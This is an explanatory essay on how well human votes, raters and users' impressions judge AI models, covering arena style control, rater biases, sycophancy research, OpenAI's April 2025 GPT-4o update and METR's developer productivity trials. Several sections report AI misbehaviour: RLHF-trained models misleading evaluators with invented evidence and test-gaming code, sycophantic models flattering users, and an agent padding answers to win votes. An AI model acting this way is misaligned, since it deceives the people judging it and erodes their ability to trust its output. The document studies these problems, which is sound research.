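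Voters may also like formatting most where it has a purpose. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of being preferred on programming requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. Bold type helped with advice and summaries but had no detectable benefit for translation. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keywords and call this analysis exploratory.

The fuller version of the adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, which will reassure anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be the better of the two. But it also moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, further behind the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Pro scores much higher on an index of benchmark results.

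Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with seven capability benchmarks that use no arena votes. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Benchmark | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
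| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the fuller adjustment lowered it on six. All of these changes are within the margin of error. The comparisons share the same votes and many of the same models, so seven drops out of seven is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. The test also leaves out the most dramatic cases, because GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium could not be matched to the Epoch index.

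The expected improvement did not appear, which counts against the idea that style control only removes error. But this doesn't show that formatting helps readers. Models that used more bold, lists and headers also tended to have higher unadjusted ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. If the companies that train the most capable models also train them to format heavily, formatting will be a sign of ability whether or not it helps readers, and controlling for it will make a ranking agree less with benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks also check only whether an answer is correct, so a model gets no credit on them for being easier to follow.

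### Ten models trained by AI agents

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison of assistants that had been trained by other AI models. They gave ten leading AI models six days each to turn the same NVIDIA base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to hold a conversation, into an assistant. The ten models chose the data and wrote the training code themselves. Visitors to a conference and to a website then compared the assistants without knowing which was which, and 795 votes went into the ratings.

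The researchers also ran 20 benchmarks. On 12 of them, they measured how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own finished version each assistant had closed, and took the median as its overall progress. This median had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the unadjusted human ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones. With only ten assistants, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so the 0.01 difference is not meaningful.

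Style nevertheless had a large effect on the votes. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive contests, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Controlling for style narrowed the gap between the best and worst assistants from 365 points to 208. A Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the models, so it hardly changes when an adjustment mainly brings the ratings closer together.

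The weights were also unstable. Lists had a weight of 0.29, compared with 0.03 in the big arena's published weights, and length had 0.17, compared with 0.25. In a second round of voting about a week later, the weight on length rose to 0.39 and the weight on bold fell from 0.22 to roughly zero. Some of this is noise from small samples, but two arenas using the same formula may still correct for style by quite different amounts.

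Before the second round, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last in the first round. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens in that round to 508 in the second. Even with style control, its rating rose by 172 points relative to NVIDIA's model, while its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points.

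An adjustment for length should have cancelled any gain that came from length alone, so either the longer answers contained things people wanted or the adjustment was too weak for such a large change. The content probably explains a good part of the gain, since a fifth of the assistant's earlier answers were under 150 characters, too short to explain much. Ratings could also improve without longer answers, as another assistant gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

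One agent nevertheless concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever", and changed its training data and instructions to produce longer answers. AI companies face the same temptation. They often train models with a reward model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer and can exaggerate those preferences. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on arena votes in which style conflicted with the preferred answer. The reward models picked the preferred answer between 20% and 51% of the time. Style control gives developers less reason to pad their models' answers, which is a benefit even if the adjusted ranking is no more accurate.

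### What the three views can make of this

In the second round, style control put NVIDIA's model level with the assistant that GPT-6 Astra had trained, at 1,054 and 1,061 points. Yet in 65 direct contests near the end of the voting, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the Astra-trained assistant 18 times. (Some of these contests allowed web searches, which the ratings exclude.)

For someone who treats impressions as the standard, 39 to 18 is the result that matters and the unadjusted ranking is the right one for checking a benchmark, because people will use the models with their usual length and formatting. A defender of impressions could still prefer the adjusted ranking because people who know the models well agree with it more, but would then have to justify giving experienced users' opinions priority over voters' choices.

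Supporters of measured results have often welcomed style control as a way to remove bias from the votes. The French data and RSI Arena give little reason to believe that it makes votes a better guide to ability. The same doubt applies to benchmarks that builders tuned to match the adjusted votes. Arena-Hard's highest agreement figure, 98.6%, came from a comparison with adjusted votes. If the adjustment removes some real merit, a benchmark that matches those votes will also fail to measure that merit.

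Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which fits the view that no single kind of evidence is the standard. If a model keeps its place in both, its position doesn't depend on how one interprets style. If it moves by 40 places, the votes alone can't show how good it is, and disagreeing with either ranking doesn't show that a benchmark is invalid. Publishing both seems the most defensible use of style control on the evidence so far.

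### The experiment that would separate the readings

Researchers could learn much more by showing people the same content in different forms. The arena's operators said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for a controlled experiment in September 2026.

The closest study is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. GPT-4o then rewrote them again without the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair were its rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers also had reward models judge the same pairs.

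The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, so people must usually have preferred the list too. This suggests that structure can win votes without extra content. Across all five features, which also included vagueness and flattery, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated version. The average correlation between a feature and the choices made was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

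The results for length are harder to interpret, because it is difficult to lengthen an answer without adding information. In one published example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds that people should jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers the stress hormone cortisol. Anyone who preferred the long answer might have done so for the advice rather than the length.

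An arena could easily test the effect of formatting by removing the headers, bold type and lists from one of the two answers, chosen at random, before showing them. To test length, it would need two longer versions of an answer, one with added padding and one with added useful information. If voters preferred the padded version to the original, their preference for length would be a bias. If they preferred only the informative version, much of the weight style control gives to length would reflect content, and the adjustment would penalise models for including useful information.

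Formatting needs a further measurement, because a layout that wins votes may also help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved how much people learned from teaching materials. Those participants weren't choosing between two chatbots, so the finding may not apply here. Researchers could check by asking voters a few questions about what they had just read, or by timing how long they took to find a particular instruction. If formatted answers won more votes and readers also understood them better, style control would be discounting a real merit. The case for calling the preference a bias would be much stronger if formatted answers won more votes without helping readers understand more or find instructions faster.

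## Whether raters notice flattery and factual errors

When Feuer and colleagues inserted a false statement into every answer, judge models hardly lowered their scores. Human voters might have penalized the errors more. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by showing people answers with known faults.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some had sound facts but bad spelling or grammar. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended fault. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 pairwise comparisons of the answers. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the researchers call experts, judged 200 of the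 same pairs. GPT-4 also served as a judge.

These are some of the resulting Elo ratings, which start at 1000:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Bad grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
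| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

If a tie counts as half a win, these ratings imply that the long correct answer beats the one with several major errors 59% of the time when crowd workers judge, 83% when experts judge and 97% when GPT-4 judges. The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Careless clicking may explain part of the crowd's result, because random choices pull every rating towards 1000. But it would not explain why the crowd rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones. GPT-4 showed a milder form of the same fault, rating long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, sometimes after identifying the errors.

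### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to check 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, based on whatever they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, so the score was a deficient criterion for factual accuracy.

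The workers also saw some answers that belonged to a different question. Moving an answer to another question makes it irrelevant but adds no false statements. The workers were told to judge facts regardless of the request, yet they reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, which looks like a halo effect.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers missed more factual errors when the wording was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. The correlation between assertiveness and overall marks was 0.68. The missed errors suggest that raters were biased towards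 assertive answers, though the correlation alone would not prove this, since better answers may deserve more confidence. The main weakness is that the researchers who estimated the true error rates had also proposed the hypothesis.

### Training a model on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns from a reward model that stands in for human raters. If the raters miss certain errors, the model may learn to make more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects the people who judge the answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

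Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One version learned from a reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes, and another from a reward model built on people's judgements of similar arguments. A second small model wrote programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

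Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Mistaken judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
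| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made the models' answers barely more correct. In the second row, the freelancers judged those answers less accurately than random guessing would have.

The freelancers' comments help to explain why. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, including false statistics, was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

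Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward probably caused the other models' failures. The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval, because the researchers designed that reward to imitate people's habits. The models were also very small by 2026 standards. Still, the first row is a problem for anyone who validates benchmarks with arena votes, because training on those votes produced a model that people approved of more but that was no better at the task.

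### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters preferred answers that agreed with the user. They used hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

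But a user may be right, in which case a good answer should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates valid user claims from invalid ones. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments matched people's labels on about 92% of the examples checked. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

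| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and the arena, and 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values in five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

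That is fair for the three datasets together, but the arena is the one benchmark builders use as a criterion, and its voters leaned most towards agreement where the user's moral claim was invalid. Their preference for agreeable answers also rose from 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. The two answers in an arena contest usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have had other merits. Even so, the arena result is a reason not to use votes to check a benchmark of honest personal advice.

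It also seems to matter whether the rater is the person being flattered. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time, and tested flattery on 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The raters were reading replies to an imaginary user, and they chose the flattering version only about half the time. Sharma and colleagues gave crowd workers 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that endorsed it and an answer that explained why it was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes came from failing to spot a falsehood, not from being flattered.

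In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, described in Cheng's 2025 preprint, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

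Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In a regression in the same preprint, sycophancy raised the quality rating by 0.38 and participants' belief that they were in the right by 1.08. The effect on the quality rating was modest, but people often prefer one leading model to another only slightly, so it could change how the models rank.

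Many people do not seem to recognise flattery from AI models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes further work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and also rated them as less biased. A defender of impressions might answer that people are entitled to enjoy agreement, but those who mistake it for impartial advice are wrong about the model, not just expressing a preference.

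This also affects vibe-testing. The same paper cites an experiment in which users stated a wrong belief about the answer, and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. A tester who hints at the answer they expect may get that answer back and be impressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. An anonymous arena has no such profile, so a person whose chatbot remembers them may be judging a more flattering product than arena voters see.

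### Bias that models add when they imitate raters

Judge models and reward models are used in place of human raters, but they can have faults that people do not share. When shown the flattering answers from Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, three commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The reward models in that study chose flattery about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on roughly 41% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

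Sharma and colleagues found a stronger bias in the preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored the persuasive endorsement above a bare correction. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the same preference model selected fewer sycophantic answers, so it must have been able to detect some of the falsehoods it had been rewarding.

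The instructions given to a judge can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, likely to make a judge model favour sycophancy. They wrote marking schemes that either emphasised or suppressed each value, and used them to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasising schemes agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. This shows that a marking scheme can cause sycophancy, but not that most do, because randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

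Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a way to measure what a judge adds. They assume that

judge's score = β × people's preference + γ × feature,

where the feature could be an answer's length or the tone of its writing. Given some human ratings of the same answers, a computer can estimate β and γ. If γ is zero, the judge values the feature exactly as much as its agreement with people would predict. Otherwise, subtracting the last term and dividing by β gives an estimate of what people would have preferred.

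This corrects the judge only for its differences from people. If both overlook confident falsehoods to the same degree, γ for confidence is zero and the correction does not fix the problem.

### Whether better conditions help

Defenders of human judgement can fairly reply that many of these raters had little time, no special knowledge and no way to look anything up. Sharma and colleagues kept their crowd workers off the internet to study how people judge matters outside their expertise. The evidence that better conditions help raters is mixed.

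Expertise has the most support as a factor that helps raters notice errors. Wu and Aji's experts penalised major errors far more than the crowd did. But these experts were well-educated generalists, not specialists in the questions' subjects, and they spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowd was required to spend only 20 seconds. Some of their advantage may have come from care rather than knowledge. They still rated a long answer with a minor error 108 points above a short correct one. The students in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced Python programmers, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs that the model wrote after its training.

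None of these experiments gave the same raters different amounts of time, but Wen and colleagues' reading test offers indirect evidence that time matters. The correct answers came from people who had worked without a time limit, while the freelancers had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. That is roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so few of the freelancers could have read all of the passage they were given as a reference.

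The students could run and test each program. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but they still made more mistakes on them. In the pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark has about 34, designed by people without a time limit. Testing helps raters only if they test the cases where a program is likely to fail.

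Crowd raters also largely missed factual errors when asked about accuracy specifically. Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The crowd gave short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955) almost the same rating for accuracy. GPT-4 rated short correct answers well above long answers with several minor errors on accuracy, the reverse of its overall ranking. Hosking and colleagues suggest training raters, paying them for good work and combining their judgements more carefully, but did not test these measures. Wen and colleagues' raters already earned twice as much for judging an answer correctly as for judging it incorrectly.

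A benchmark builder who wants human ratings to catch errors should ask people with relevant knowledge to look for them, and give those people enough time and a demanding set of checks. METR's code reviews came closer to this than an arena vote does. The remedy for flattery is less clear, because expertise in a subject may not stop people from being swayed by praise. Having someone other than the user judge the answer may help more.

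### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between two groups' impressions of a planned update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company trained and checked the update, and why it went ahead with the release.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

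Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new model behaved. The first was offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tests for personality and for abilities such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The second was A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions. These users seemed to like the model. The third was "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend time talking to the model. Some of these testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

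OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those doubts, but launched it because users who had tried it responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

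OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is right but incomplete, because the A/B tests also recorded people's impressions. Those impressions misled the company, while the ones from the vibe checks gave it a warning, so the case doesn't justify trusting or distrusting impressions in general.

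The testers were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave and spent a long time with each one. The users in the A/B tests, by contrast, were the people being flattered. OpenAI measured their reactions partly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the same kind of feedback used for the new reward. A model that had learned to earn users' approval was therefore likely to do well in these tests even if its answers had not improved. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

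OpenAI also changed its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception, hallucination or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

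However, the testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI does not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If that happened often, their sense that the model was "slightly off" was weak evidence at the time, even though it later proved right. A stronger process would have tested a specific concern, for instance by asking the testers to bring the model bad ideas and count how many it praised.

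## Whether people can tell how much a model helps them

Most of the raters who missed errors had only minutes to judge an answer and no stake in whether it worked. Someone who has used a model for months has had to repair its mistakes, and might judge more accurately how much it helps. METR tested this by asking experienced programmers how much time AI saved them and comparing their answers with the time they actually took.

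### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards they reported how long the task had taken, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

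The developers defined the tasks before the random assignment. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished tasks. Both counts can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write wordier code or a developer may split one task into two.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

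log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε.

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and ε is the remaining variation. The proportional change in time due to AI is exp(β) − 1. In a simple comparison of averages, tasks on which developers could use AI took 34% longer. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced this to 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

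The table shows what each group's estimate implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 62 |
| The developers, before the tasks | 76 |
| The developers, after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers' estimate was 43 minutes below the measured result before the study, and taking part reduced that gap by only 4 minutes. Even at the favourable end of the interval, where AI adds only 2 minutes, their estimate after the study would be 22 minutes too low. The trial was fairly short, since each developer finished only eight or nine tasks with AI allowed and the average task took two hours. But most of them had already used language models for tens to hundreds of hours.

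The developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code that Cursor generated. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the code by hand.

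### Objections to the trial

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest, which weakens the objection that the developers didn't know their tools. Nobody clearly improved over the first 50 hours either. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer told METR that he or she had misreported more than 100 hours of earlier use. Including that developer's tasks brings the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours of experience to about zero.

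Becker and colleagues agree that the setting was unusually hard for AI, and they write that AI might speed people up a lot on a small new project or in unfamiliar code. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. People who depend heavily on AI may also have declined to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Some participants said that the experiment led them to use AI where it didn't help.

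These are good reasons not to generalise from the 19% figure, but they do little to explain why the developers misjudged their own work. A person who is slow because a tool is new, or because the project is too large for it, could still notice being slow.

Two other objections do bear on the gap between belief and measurement. First, the developers timed themselves, so their records could have been wrong instead of their beliefs. But for the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' own times. Second, the developers may have done extra work on the AI tasks, such as adding tests or tidying nearby code, and counted it as time saved. They did write 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. Extra work may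 therefore account for some of the gap, but the trial can't show how much.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR measured the slowdown with the tools of early 2025. In August of that year it began a new experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 others, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can work on a task for some time on their own.

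In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from it.

More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long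 any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the published data and found an overall time saving of 6%. AI saved 12% on tasks where the developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so their forecasts may have contained some information about where AI would help. This evidence is weak, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly for the larger difference it produced and gave no margins of error. TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing tasks and developers, deliberately tilted towards a high figure, which raised the overall saving to 20%.

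The developers who refused to work without AI had a strong impression of its value. They may have been right, but the experiment has no measurements of the tasks on which they were most convinced it helped. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to a fair comparison.

The new results also don't show whether people now judge the benefit more accurately. When METR surveyed technical workers in spring 2026, the only study it knew of that had measured both perceived and actual time savings in the same people was its own 2025 trial. The slowdown found in that trial is out of date, but the gap of 39 percentage points between perceived and actual savings is still the best evidence on how well experienced users judge the benefit.

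### The difference between speed and value

In its spring survey, METR asked 349 people, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI helped them. One question was about speed and three were about value, meaning how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their managers. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording.

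Both answers can be true, because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up, and four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more to her project than another four hours of her usual work, AI has not increased the value of her week.

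A benchmark builder who used reported speed as a criterion would therefore favour models that make unimportant jobs quick. Value is the better criterion, but it is harder to estimate. In two of its questions about value, METR asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and what fraction of the value would have remained without it. METR designed the two questions so that their answers should be roughly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably.

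METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic, and METR leans weakly towards this explanation. They may instead have overreacted to the trial, or AI may help less with the work they do.

METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. For two of them, it could inspect published work, and it was confident that both overstated the gain. Two more gave descriptions that didn't fit what METR believed agents could do. One respondent seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge. Seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the median respondent, and the reviewers' views of AI may have influenced their verdicts.

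The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong opinions. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, which is consistent with believing it is very useful. METR suggests that companies surveying their staff also ask managers about their teams, since managers may have a more realistic view.

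The respondents also looked back at March 2025, and their median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable then. The developers in the trial, who were working at about that time, believed afterwards that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 0.84 times as fast. The survey covered different people, some of whom may have had work that suited AI better. Still, there is no sign in the survey that another year of experience had made people doubt their earlier beliefs about the older tools.

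Research on programmers in general shows a similar pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that perceived effects on productivity were more positive than objectively measured ones. But the studies it covered used different tools and people, so the review can't show how far any one group was mistaken. METR describes a similar problem in its own field, where most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, when models were better.

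### Why people may overestimate the benefit

One possible explanation is a placebo effect, in which people feel helped because they expect to be. Researchers have tested this by telling participants that an AI was helping them when it wasn't.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people two sets of 40 word puzzles. They falsely told each person that, for one set, an AI was watching them through a webcam and choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve an average of 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 in each set (61.2% and 60.8%). Afterwards, they still rated their performance higher on the set with the supposed AI. In an earlier experiment, where each person heard only one description, the webcam story made no clear difference,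 so the effect may depend on people comparing the two conditions.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to reverse the effect. They told about half of 64 participants that an AI would make them worse at recognising letters, and the rest that it would make them better. Both groups were optimistic about working with it. Participants' estimates of their score, made before and after the task, averaged 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They did do slightly better when they thought the AI was on, responding about 7 milliseconds faster and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%, but this improvement was far smaller than the one they estimated.

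A newer experiment weakens the case. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse and twice told them it had AI support. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but their speed and accuracy were the same, and afterwards they did not rate their performance, their workload or the mouse's usability any differently. With 28 people, the study could have missed a small effect. People may also drop a false expectation more easily when the device is familiar and they can see at once whether each click hit the target. Programming gives much slower feedback, so the word puzzles may be the closer comparison, though none of these tasks is much like a week of work.

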